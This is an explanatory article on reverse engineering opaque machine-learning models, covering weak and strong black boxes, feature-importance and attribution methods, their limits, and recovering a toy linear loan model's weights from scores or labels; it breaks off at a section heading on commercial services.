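# Reverse engineering weakly opaque machine learning models to recover their decision logic

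## Weak and strong black boxes

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes a list of facts, such as the entries on a loan application, and returns a prediction, such as the probability that the applicant will repay. People call the model a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. Reverse engineering it means working out its decision logic from that behaviour: which inputs matter, whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and sometimes the exact rule.

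A regulator may probe a lender's model to find out whether it uses something the law forbids, and a rejected applicant may do so to learn what to change. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) lists less respectable motives, including avoiding the fees that providers charge per prediction and evading a spam or fraud filter. The techniques are largely the same whoever uses them, so much of the evidence on what probing can recover comes from computer security.

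### Bathaee's two types

Reverse engineering can recover far more of the decision logic from some models than from others. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, the lawyer Yavar Bathaee (2018) called the two ends of this range weak and strong black boxes. He wanted to determine when legal tests of intent and causation could still work on an AI's decisions.

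He defines a strong black box as one that is "entirely opaque to humans". Nobody can determine how the AI arrived at a decision or prediction, what information determined the outcome, or how its variables rank in importance. Nobody can reverse engineer it from its decisions after the fact, either.

A weak black box is opaque, but an investigator who probes it can get "a loose ranking of the importance of the variables", which may give them "a limited and imprecise ability to predict" what the model will do. A model counts as weak whether probing shows only that missed payments matter more than income or recovers every number in the formula. Reconstruction techniques differ mainly in how much they recover beyond a loose ranking.

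Bathaee traces opacity to two sources, complexity and dimensionality. Complexity makes deep neural networks opaque. These networks pass their inputs through layers of simple connected units called artificial neurons. Thousands or hundreds of thousands of neurons produce a decision together, and no single one holds a distinct part of the reasoning, so in most cases nobody can learn what was important to the decision from a neuron or group of neurons. Bathaee compares this to riding a bicycle, which a rider can describe in detail without enabling a beginner to do it.

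Dimensionality affects simpler models as well. His example is the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with the line that leaves the widest margin on either side. If it classifies people as men or women by height and weight, anyone can plot the data on paper and see the line. A third variable turns the line into a plane. With 17 variables, or 1,000, nobody can picture the dividing surface, which may also be curved.

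Both accounts explain why a person cannot read a model, but not whether the model resists probing. A person cannot picture a flat dividing surface in 1,000 dimensions, but the surface is fully described by 1,000 weights and one constant, and those weights are a good start on ranking the inputs by importance. Two years before Bathaee's article, Tramèr and colleagues had already copied support vector machines and neural networks using only queries. The kind of algorithm alone is therefore poor evidence of whether a model is a weak or strong black box. This does not refute Bathaee, who calls the two types "idealizations" in a footnote and adds that a real AI may show only some of the constraints they describe.

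### Opacity and secrecy

A model can also be hard to understand because its owner keeps it secret. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Burrell distinguishes deliberate corporate or state secrecy from opacity due to the public's lack of technical training and opacity that comes from machine learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which they work. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports Boge's distinction between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it learns, and probing a finished model addresses only the second kind.

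*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the clearest case of secrecy without complexity. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors, but experts designed it by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand the model if its owner published it. The reverse case is a neural network whose owner releases every weight. An investigator knows the model's input variables and form and can examine its parts one by one, which is more than an outsider can do with a secret formula that accepts no queries. Rudin also notes that outsiders could easily reverse engineer a secret model with few variables, so an owner who wants to keep the secret has a reason to make the model complicated.

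An Austrian case shows that an automated assessment can remain opaque even if its secrecy is lifted. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit scorer Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet claimed it was a trade secret. The information it did give her suggested that her credit standing was very good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that merely giving her "a complex mathematical formula" would not satisfy her right to an explanation, because she could not be expected to understand it.

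Some formulas are open and simple. The German credit bureau SCHUFA describes its new score as a plain sum of points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999, and calls it completely transparent. However, companies can get additional credit data from the bureau on request, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), though SCHUFA denies that this makes it less open than it claims. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four cases about the bureau's explanations back to Dresden for a new hearing in October 2026.

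### A loan model with two inputs

A small invented model makes the vocabulary concrete. Suppose a lender scores each applicant by this formula:

$$\text{log-odds of approval} = -1 + 0.04 \times \text{income in thousands} - 0.9 \times \text{missed payments}$$

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. A probability of one half gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and higher probabilities give positive log-odds. Log-odds of $z$ correspond to a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose also that the lender approves whenever the probability is above one half, or equivalently, whenever the log-odds are above zero.

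| | Income | Missed payments | Log-odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 60,000 | 1 | −1 + 2.4 − 0.9 = 0.5 | 62% | approve |
| Applicant B | 40,000 | 2 | −1 + 1.6 − 1.8 = −1.2 | 23% | refuse |

Each row is one query: an input that someone sends to the model, together with the output that comes back.

We work in log-odds because effects add up on that scale. Another 10,000 of income adds 0.4 to anybody's log-odds. On the probability scale, the same raise takes Applicant A from 62% to 71%, while someone who earns 150,000 and has never missed a payment is already at 99.3% and can gain almost nothing. An investigator who looked only at probabilities might wrongly conclude that income works differently for different people in this model. If each missed payment lowered the log-odds of low earners more than those of high earners, that would be a real interaction,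 meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision flips. Here it lies where the formula equals zero, at an income of 25,000 plus 22,500 for every missed payment. Applicant B, who has two missed payments, would get the loan with an income above 70,000, or with the same income and no missed payments. Each of these altered applications is a counterfactual, a nearby input that would have received a different decision.

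### Four goals

What counts as success depends on what the investigator is after. In rising order of ambition, the goals are:

1. A ranking of inputs. This is all that Bathaee's definition of a weak black box requires, and it is less simple than it looks. The loan formula multiplies missed payments by 0.9 and income by only 0.04, but one missed payment weighs exactly as much as 22,500 of income, so which input matters more depends on how widely applicants differ in each.
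2. The shape of the effects. Here the investigator learns that approval becomes likelier as income rises, that the rise is a straight line in log-odds, and that the two inputs do not interact.
3. A working copy, which returns the same answers as the original, or nearly the same, for new applicants.
4. The exact parameters: −1, 0.04 and −0.9.

Reaching one step on the list does not always provide everything above it. The loan model's parameters do, but a working copy of a neural network may be another neural network, just as unreadable as the first. The copy is still useful because its owner can query it without limit and inspect its internals.

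A surrogate is a copy that is simpler than the original model and that a person can read. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) uses "reverse engineering" to mean building a surrogate by querying the black box with a set of inputs, recording its outputs, and training a comprehensible model on the input-output pairs.

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate or copy reproduces the model's outputs, and a fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it was measured on. For example, the surrogate "approve anyone who earns more than 47,500" ignores missed payments. It agrees with the loan model on every applicant with exactly one missed payment, but it wrongly refuses every applicant with no missed payments who earns between 25,000 and 47,500. Tramèr and colleagues therefore report two error rates, one over test data that resemble the training examples and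 one over inputs drawn evenly from the whole range of possible values.

A surrogate can mislead even when its fidelity is high. If it matches the model 90% of the time, it explains the other 10% of cases wrongly, as Rudin points out, and the people affected can't tell which group they are in. High fidelity also doesn't show that the surrogate's predictions are correct. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive inputs, notes that a surrogate can be highly faithful to an inaccurate model.

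The limiting case is functional equivalence, in which two models give the same output for every input, even if their internals differ. Researchers who attack real networks usually accept a slightly weaker standard. *Navigating the Deep* (2025), for instance, requires only that the copy's output differ from the original's by at most a small relative error ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

### What the investigator can see

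An investigator with score access sees the model's numerical output, such as 62% for Applicant A, while one with label-only access sees only "approve". A score therefore carries more information per query. If the lender doubled every number in the loan formula, Applicant A's probability would rise from 62% to 73%, but the decision boundary would not move, so every applicant would get the same decision. An investigator with score access could tell the two formulas apart, but one with label-only access could not. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks. It therefore measures how often its copies' labels agree with the original's on a specified distribution of inputs, separately from how well it recovers the parameters.

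Some investigators cannot query the model and have only past applications and the resulting decisions, so they cannot choose the inputs. If every high earner in those records also has a clean payment record, the investigators cannot separate the effect of income from the effect of missed payments, as they could with a few well-chosen queries.

Investigators who can query a model may still face restrictions on what they send. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, in which the investigator sets the model's inputs, from indirect queries, in which a hidden step first converts raw data into inputs, such as by turning English text into word counts. They also found services that accepted queries with some fields left blank, which made some of their attacks much more successful.

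Auditors have their own terms for levels of access and define them inconsistently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means having the logs, prompts and configuration of a deployed system without the model's weights. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), it means a partial view of the system's operation, including the probabilities from which a language model samples its words. Tramèr and colleagues would have counted such numerical outputs as ordinary black-box access. A reader therefore cannot tell from the term "black-box access" alone whether an investigator gets scores.

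### Weakness depends on the investigator

Bathaee's wording makes weakness a property of the AI. Taken literally, though, his definition of a strong black box seems to fit almost no model that an investigator can query freely. The investigator can change one input at a time, record how the output changes, and arrive at some ranking of the inputs. The ranking may be crude, and a large model may require too many queries to be practical, but these are limits on a particular investigator with a particular budget.

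The investigator's prior knowledge matters as much. An investigator who knows that the lender's model adds up two inputs in log-odds has three numbers to find. Without that knowledge, the model could have any capacity (the range of answer patterns a class of models can fit), and the investigator has to keep checking for bends and interactions that are not there. The more impressive results on neural networks rest on generous assumptions of this kind. *Navigating the Deep* assumes an attacker who knows the architecture, can submit any input, and sees the complete raw output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes attackers who know nothing about the training data and others who have similar data from the same field. Some also measure the model's response time or power use.

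*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* classifies investigations by the material available to the investigator rather than by the investigator's role, because the same party may have different access in different incidents. The loan model is so simple that a regulator with access to its scores could recover its decision logic in minutes. But Applicant B, who has one refusal letter and no way to query the model again, cannot tell whether income or missed payments led to the refusal.

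## Measuring how much each input matters

Several methods can rank a model's inputs from queries alone. They sometimes disagree because "importance" can mean how far the output moves when an input changes by a fixed amount, or how much of the output's variation among real applicants the input accounts for.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to raise one input by a step Δ, leave the others alone, and divide the change in the output by the step:

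$$d_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\Delta,\dots,x_p)-f(\mathbf{x})}{\Delta}$$

Here $f$ is the model and $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of $p$ inputs. An investigator with score access to the loan model can convert its probabilities to log-odds and find that another 10,000 of income raises the log-odds by 0.4 for both Applicant A and Applicant B. One more missed payment lowers both applicants' log-odds by 0.9.

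An effect measured from one starting point may not hold at another, so the Morris method repeats the measurement from random starting points and records the mean and spread. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, explain how to interpret the results. If the effect is always zero, the input hardly matters. If it is always the same nonzero number, the input has a linear effect that doesn't depend on the other inputs. If it varies, the input has a curved effect or interacts with other inputs, and the method cannot distinguish the two.

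Each pass takes one query for the starting point and one for each input, so the number of queries grows linearly with the number of inputs. Francom and Nachtsheim tried the method on a physics model of material strength with ten inputs. With 44 queries, it identified the same three most important inputs as a variance analysis that used two million.

### Shuffling values and dividing up the variance

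Effects per unit do not show which input matters more, because the units differ. Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, gets around this by letting real applicants set the size of the change. The investigator takes a table of applicants, shuffles one column so that people receive each other's incomes, queries the model again, and measures how much worse its predictions become:

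$$\nu_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(y^n, f(\mathbf{x}^n_{j,\text{perm}})\big)-L\big(y^n, f(\mathbf{x}^n)\big)\Big]$$

$L$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction and $y^n$ is the true outcome for applicant $n$. Outsiders rarely know who repaid, but they can use the model's original output as $y^n$. If the penalty is squared error, an input's importance is then the average squared change in output that shuffling it causes. Swapping the incomes of Applicants A and B moves each one's log-odds by 0.8, and swapping their missed payments moves them by 0.9. The squares are 0.64 and 0.81, so missed payments rank first.

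Sobol indices express importance as a share of the output's variance. They rest on splitting the model into an average, an effect for each input alone, an extra effect for each pair, and so on:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \dots$$

When the inputs are independent, the variances of these terms add up to the variance of the output. Each input then has a main index $S_i$, which covers its effect alone, and a total index $T_i$, which also covers every interaction it takes part in:

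$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[f\mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad T_i = \frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid \mathbf{x}_{-i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{x}_{-i}$ stands for all inputs except $i$, so the total index is the share of variance that remains when those inputs are known. If an input's total index exceeds its main index, the input interacts with at least one other input.

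Permutation importance is nearly the same quantity as the total index. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that for independent inputs, squared error and a perfect predictor, it equals twice the total index before division by the variance. The predictor is automatically perfect when an investigator treats the model's own outputs as the truth.

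Suppose that the lender's applicants have incomes with a standard deviation of 20,000 and missed payments with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two are independent. Income then contributes (0.04 × 20)² = 0.64 to the variance of the log-odds and missed payments contribute 0.9² = 0.81, or 44% and 56% of the total. If the lender uses the same formula in a city where incomes have a standard deviation of 30,000, income contributes 1.44 and the shares become 64% and 36%. Because the ranking depends on the population as well as the model, an auditor who reports it should specify both.

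Estimating Sobol indices can take a very large number of queries. For the material strength model, Francom and Nachtsheim found that a standard estimator was unreliable with 1,000 queries. They did better by fitting an emulator, a fast statistical copy of the model, to 1,000 queries and analysing the emulator instead. The result matched the one from two million queries to the original model. One input acting alone accounted for about 70% of the variance in the output.

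### Shapley values

When two inputs interact, the main index gives neither of them credit for the interaction and the total index gives both of them full credit. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide it between them. Imagine that an investigator learns an applicant's inputs in random order. The Shapley value of input $i$ is the average amount that learning it adds:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{u\,\not\ni\, i}\frac{|u|!\,(p-|u|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[\mathrm{val}(u\cup\{i\})-\mathrm{val}(u)\big]$$

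The sum runs over every set $u$ of other inputs, and $|u|$ is the number of inputs in the set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before $i$, and $\mathrm{val}(u)$ measures their combined contribution. If $\mathrm{val}(u)$ is the variance the inputs in $u$ explain together, the Shapley values add up to the total variance.

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, by Datta, Sen and Zick, justifies the formula with a uniqueness theorem. The theorem shows that no other formula treats interchangeable inputs equally, assigns shares that add up to the total, and never gives an input less when its contributions rise. An exact calculation covers every subset of the inputs, or 131,072 subsets for 17 inputs, so practitioners usually estimate the result by sampling.

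The popular method SHAP applies the formula to one person's output. Here $\mathrm{val}(u)$ is the model's average output given that person's values for the inputs in $u$. Suppose the average applicant earns 50,000 and has missed one payment, which gives average log-odds of 0.1. Applicant B's −1.2 is then the average of 0.1, minus 0.4 for income and minus 0.9 for missed payments.

### The direction and shape of an effect

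Variance shares are never negative, so they do not show whether income helps or hurts. Partial dependence does. The investigator sets every applicant's income to 30,000 and averages the outputs, then does the same at 40,000, and so on:

$$PD_j(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x,\mathbf{x}^n_{-j})$$

When the loan model's output is in log-odds, the result is a straight line that rises by 0.04 per thousand of income. An individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate line for each applicant, also shows interactions. If the lines are parallel, the input has the same effect for every applicant.

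Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects as an alternative that keeps queries close to real data:

$$ALE_j(x) = \int_{x_{\min}}^{x} E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\middle|\,x_j=t\right]dt$$

The investigator divides incomes into narrow brackets and queries the model twice for each applicant, with income set to the bottom and then the top of the applicant's bracket. The average difference within a bracket is the local effect, and adding up the local effects across brackets gives the curve. In the loan model, every bracket of 10,000 adds 0.4. With 1,000 applicants, accumulated local effects take 2,000 queries, while partial dependence at 50 income levels takes 50,000.

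### Inputs that matter only together

An input can affect every decision and still have an average effect of zero. Suppose a model outputs yes when exactly one of A and B is present, and each is present in half of all cases, independently of the other. Adding A changes a no to a yes when B is absent and a yes to a no when B is present. These effects cancel out in the average, even though changing A alone always changes the decision.

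| Measure | Result for A, and equally for B |
|---|---|
| Average effect of adding it | 0 |
| Partial dependence | flat at one half |
| Sobol main index | 0% |
| Sobol total index | 100% |
| Decisions that change when its column is shuffled | 50% |
| Shapley share of variance | 50% |

The lower three measures detect that A matters, but a 50% Shapley share does not show that A matters only through B. To find the pair, an investigator can use the H statistic from Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It compares the partial dependence on two inputs jointly with the sum of their separate partial dependences, after shifting each to average zero:

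$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_n\big[PD_{jk}(x_j^n,x_k^n)-PD_j(x_j^n)-PD_k(x_k^n)\big]^2}{\sum_n PD_{jk}(x_j^n,x_k^n)^2}$$

If the effects are additive, H² is 0. In the example, the separate curves are flat and the joint one is not, so H² is 1.

The measured strength of an interaction depends on the scale of the output. Suppose there are four equally common applicants, one for each combination of income (40,000 or 80,000) and missed payments (none or two). The loan model has no interaction in log-odds, so H² is 0 on that scale. H² is about 1% when computed from probabilities and 33% when computed from approvals and refusals alone, because the model refuses only the applicant with both the low income and the missed payments. An investigator who sees only labels could easily mistake a model that is additive in log-odds for one with a strong interaction.

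Small values of H² also arise by chance. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes Friedman and Popescu's remedy, which is to recompute the statistic for models fitted to artificial data without interactions. An outsider cannot refit the original model and would have to run this check on a copy. The number of pairs is another obstacle, since 17 inputs make 136 pairs and 1,000 make 499,500. Pairwise tests can also miss interactions among three inputs. If a model outputs yes when an odd number of A, B and C are present, every pair looks irrelevant, and only a test of one input against all the others together finds the pattern.

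Changing one input at a time can also miss the influence of inputs that interact, depending on their starting values. Datta and colleagues describe a classifier that gives a positive result only for people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, changing either input alone doesn't affect the result. They found the same problem in a classifier that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, replacing any single input with random values had no influence on the outcome. They therefore also measure the influence of changing sets of inputs together.

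### Correlated inputs and impossible people

Shuffling a column breaks its relation to the other columns. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy creates records of pregnant men. The training data contain no such people, so the model's predictions for them depend on how its algorithm extrapolates.

Hooker and Mentch tested how correlation between inputs affects permutation importance, using a simulated linear rule with ten inputs. Five inputs had a weight of 1, and another had a weight of 1.2. When all inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for linear models, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks. They then gave two of the five a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The ranking stayed correct for the linear models, but for the forests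 and networks, those two ranked above the other three and often above the input with a weight of 1.2.

Implausible combinations of inputs can also distort importance scores for linear regression when it includes interaction terms. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted such a model to Boston house prices, and the most important input was the share of land zoned for large plots, with a permutation importance of about 220. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible combinations, that figure fell to 0.72. SHAP values were distorted too. For a house with a predicted price of 6.0, SHAP attributed 448 to the property tax rate, and the calculation drew on a prediction of −1,000 for that house.

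Their restricted shuffle first transforms every input to follow a bell curve. It then predicts each input from the others, shuffles only the part they fail to predict, and converts back. However, this makes inputs that duplicate each other look unimportant. In Hooker and Mentch's rule, a correlation of 0.9 between two inputs cuts the correct importance of each from 0.167 to 0.033, although their weights stay the same. Hooker and Mentch also suggest dropping an input and retraining, but an outsider can't retrain someone else's model. Training a new one shows how useful the input is in general, rather than how the original model uses it.

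Whether unrestricted shuffling is a mistake depends on the purpose. A forest does give those odd answers about impossible people, and an investigator who wants a copy that matches it everywhere needs to know them. But they distract a regulator who wants to know what drives decisions about actual applicants.

Correlation between inputs also makes the percentages unreliable. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that when inputs are dependent, the decomposition behind Sobol indices is no longer unique, so an index is no longer a percentage of variance explained. Shapley shares are still positive and sum to one, but they can give a positive share to an input the model doesn't use. For example, if a model uses only income and everyone in a given postcode earns the same, knowing the postcode is as informative as knowing the income, so each gets a Shapley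 share of 50%.

### Proxies

Datta and colleagues break correlations to separate the inputs a model uses from those that merely accompany them. In their example, a moving company's hiring model reads both gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, and it approves 20% of women. When the analyst replaces every woman's gender with a random value, the number approved does not change, but doing the same with lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20%. The model therefore relies on lifting ability, which an employer may be able to defend in court as a business necessity.

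Their general measure, Quantitative Input Influence, is the difference that randomizing an input makes to some quantity of interest $Q$:

$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i)$$

$X$ is the real population, and $X_{-i}U_i$ is the same population with each person's value for input $i$ replaced by a random draw. The investigator needs to be able to query the model freely and needs a dataset of realistic people.

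Suppose the company now deletes gender from the model. Gender's influence is then zero, but women may still do worse because another input acts as a proxy for gender. To find this proxy, the investigator can choose the gap between men's and women's hiring rates as $Q$ and randomize the remaining inputs one at a time. The input whose randomization shrinks the gap most is the strongest single proxy. This test requires knowing each person's gender, so an auditor who receives only the model's inputs may be unable to run it.

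### The attribution impossibility theorem

People often use SHAP values to answer questions about small changes, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for many models the answers may be no better than guesses. The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. SHAP is one, and so is Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input. A complete method hands out exactly the difference between this person's output and the average output over a set of reference cases, called the baseline:

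$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(\mathbf{x}) - E[f(X)]$$

A linear method treats each input separately whenever the model just adds up separate effects.

A model with a single input shows why this goes wrong. Suppose a score depends only on income, and an applicant who earns 40,000 wants to know whether earning slightly more would help. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score at all incomes. If the scores for incomes above 60,000 change, the average and the attribution change too, even though the scores near 40,000 stay the same. A score that rises with income at 40,000 and one that falls there can therefore have the same attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value, there is a model with both.

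They state the result in terms of a test that uses the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours. Its sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is the worst-case probability of not raising a false alarm. For any such test,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

and a coin toss already achieves 1.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, the class of models must be flexible enough to behave differently near the applicant than elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, so SHAP values for the loan model in log-odds remain trustworthy.

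The theorem describes the worst case, so attribution methods might work better on the networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients and LIME, which fits a readable model around one case, did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat random guessing on images.

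Completeness and linearity can coexist, since SHAP has both, although Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, summarize the theorem as proof that they cannot. The theorem shows that the inference from an attribution to the model's behaviour near the input fails. It does not cover rankings over a whole population, such as permutation importance.

Direct queries also escape it. If the output cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of the input, then $n$ random queries within a distance δ detect a response larger than ε with probability at least

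$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L$ = 1, a 5% change in the input and a 1% change in the output, five queries give 92%. The cost rises exponentially when several inputs may act jointly. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for over 90%.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, scores for single inputs fail but scores for whole groups succeed. This suggests scoring "credit history" as a whole before scoring each entry in it.

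### How far the methods disagree

Analysts who run two methods on the same model often get different answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and found frequent disagreement. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% ran into the problem in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable, where 1 means that two methods rank the inputs in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

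The same paper argues that most such conflicts are misunderstandings. A gradient measures the response to a tiny change and SHAP measures a departure from an average, so there is no reason to expect them to rank inputs in the same order. The paper recommends checking that both methods explain the same output, with the same inputs and baseline, before calling the result a disagreement. Francom and Nachtsheim's physics model supports this, since two different rankings of its inputs were both correct. Variance-based measures put input 3 second and input 7 third, while a measure based on the whole distribution of outputs reversed them.

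Methods that measure similar things agree fairly well. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) compared the rankings from its own decomposition with those from three versions of SHAP, averaging importance over many cases. The mean rank correlations ranged from 0.91 to 0.93, and the lowest single correlation was 0.76. Random sampling adds a little noise. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), two runs of LIME on the same cases had a rank correlation of 0.944.

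Retraining is a larger source of instability. Caraker and colleagues report that importance rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets when they retrained the same kind of model with a different random seed. They explain this with a computer-checked theorem. When two inputs are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on either one, so a ranking that is accurate for each model must change from one model to another. The only stable ranking is a tie. They give the example of a lender whose model alternates between income and debt-to-income ratio as its main reason for refusals. A ranking can still be correct for one fixed model, but an auditor's findings may no longer hold after the lender retrains.

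### What a loose ranking predicts

A ranking is most dependable at the bottom. If inputs vary independently, an unrestricted total index of zero means that the model does not depend on the input, and an investigator can leave it out of further queries. A finite sample can only show that this is likely, since a test on 1,000 applicants will usually miss a rule that affects one in 10,000.

The ranking of the remaining inputs is less useful than it seems. *Cutpurse* (2026) tested whether rankings help an attacker copy models of tabular data. It compared copies built by varying the inputs that SHAP ranked highest with copies built by varying random inputs. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, using the ranking changed fidelity by an average of −0.16 percentage points (95% interval −1.77 to 1.35). It raised fidelity for some models and lowered it for others, including a drop of 11.2 points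 for a mushroom classifier.

A correct ranking of inputs can still lead to wrong predictions about individual decisions. In the first city, missed payments matter more than income. Someone who knew only this, and that missed payments count against an applicant, would expect a person with none to do better than a person with two. But the loan model refuses an applicant who earns 20,000 and has never missed a payment (log-odds of −0.2), and approves one who earns 80,000 and has missed two (log-odds of 0.4). Predicting these decisions requires knowing the weights.

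## Recovering linear scores and decision trees exactly

An investigator who sees scores can find the weights of a linear model with very few queries. A linear model with $d$ inputs has $d$ weights and one constant, and each query gives one equation in those $d+1$ unknowns:

$$w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side turns the probability $p$ that the model returned back into log-odds. With $d+1$ well-chosen queries there are as many equations as unknowns. The loan model has two inputs, so it takes three queries:

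| Income in thousands | Missed payments | Probability | Log-odds | What the query gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26.9% | −1 | constant: −1 |
| 50 | 0 | 73.1% | 1 | income: (1 + 1) / 50 = 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 13.0% | −1.9 | missed payments: −1.9 + 1 = −0.9 |

Any three queries work as long as they do not lie on one line. Querying incomes of 0, 50,000 and 100,000, all with no missed payments, would give the income weight twice and leave the weight on missed payments unknown.

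Three such equations in three unknowns always have a solution, even if the model isn't linear, so the investigator should use a fourth query to check the recovered formula. It predicts a probability of 52.5% for someone with an income of 50,000 and one missed payment. If the model returns anything else, the inputs interact or one of them has a curved effect.

No method can guarantee an exact answer with fewer queries than the model has parameters. *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions* (2026) proves that after $B$ exact scores from a model with $m$ parameters, the worst-case error of any method is at least proportional to $(m-B)/(m+2)$, even if the investigator bases each query on earlier answers. Far fewer scores can be enough for a close copy. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face recognition model with 412,160 unknowns by solving only 41,216 equations, and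 the copy's probabilities were off by around 0.001.

### Finding the boundary from labels

If the lender returns only "approve" or "refuse", a single answer no longer yields an equation. But the log-odds are zero everywhere on the decision boundary, so an investigator can find points on the boundary and write an equation for each.

Binary search finds them. The investigator starts with one income that the model refuses and one that it approves, queries the midpoint, and keeps the half in which the decision changes. For applicants with no missed payments and incomes between 0 and 128,000, the search runs as follows:

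| Income queried | Decision | Threshold lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | approve | 0 and 64,000 |
| 32,000 | approve | 0 and 32,000 |
| 16,000 | refuse | 16,000 and 32,000 |
| 24,000 | refuse | 24,000 and 32,000 |
| 28,000 | approve | 24,000 and 28,000 |
| 26,000 | approve | 24,000 and 26,000 |
| 25,000 | refuse | 25,000 and 26,000 |

Ten more queries narrow the range to less than one unit of currency, and the threshold turns out to be 25,000. A second search among applicants with one missed payment finds a threshold of 47,500. With income in thousands, this gives two equations:

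$$25w_1 + b = 0, \qquad 47.5w_1 + w_2 + b = 0$$

They give $b = -25w_1$ and $w_2 = -22.5w_1$. The investigator learns that one missed payment cancels out 22,500 of income, but can't learn the size of $w_1$ because any positive value gives the same decisions, as with the doubled loan formula.

If the model returns only labels, the investigator needs $d$ boundary points instead of $d+1$ scores, and finding each point requires a separate search. At 17 queries per search, a model with 17 inputs takes 289 queries instead of 18. At least one input that affects the decision, such as income, must also vary in fine steps. The investigator cannot search along a yes-or-no input, but can switch it from no to yes and search along income again.

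An investigator who has only past decisions can use the same geometry. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) describes exactly which further decisions follow from a set of known ones if the rule is linear. For example, the lender approved Applicant A (income 60,000, one missed payment) and refused Applicant B (income 40,000, two missed payments). The step from B to A raised the log-odds from below zero to above it, and under a linear rule, repeating the step raises them by the same amount. The lender must therefore approve someone with an income of 80,000 and no missed payments. Reversing the step from B shows that it must also refuse someone with an income of 20,000 and three missed payments. For larger sets of records, a computer can check whether every linear rule that fits the records gives a new applicant the same decision.

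### Tests on commercial services

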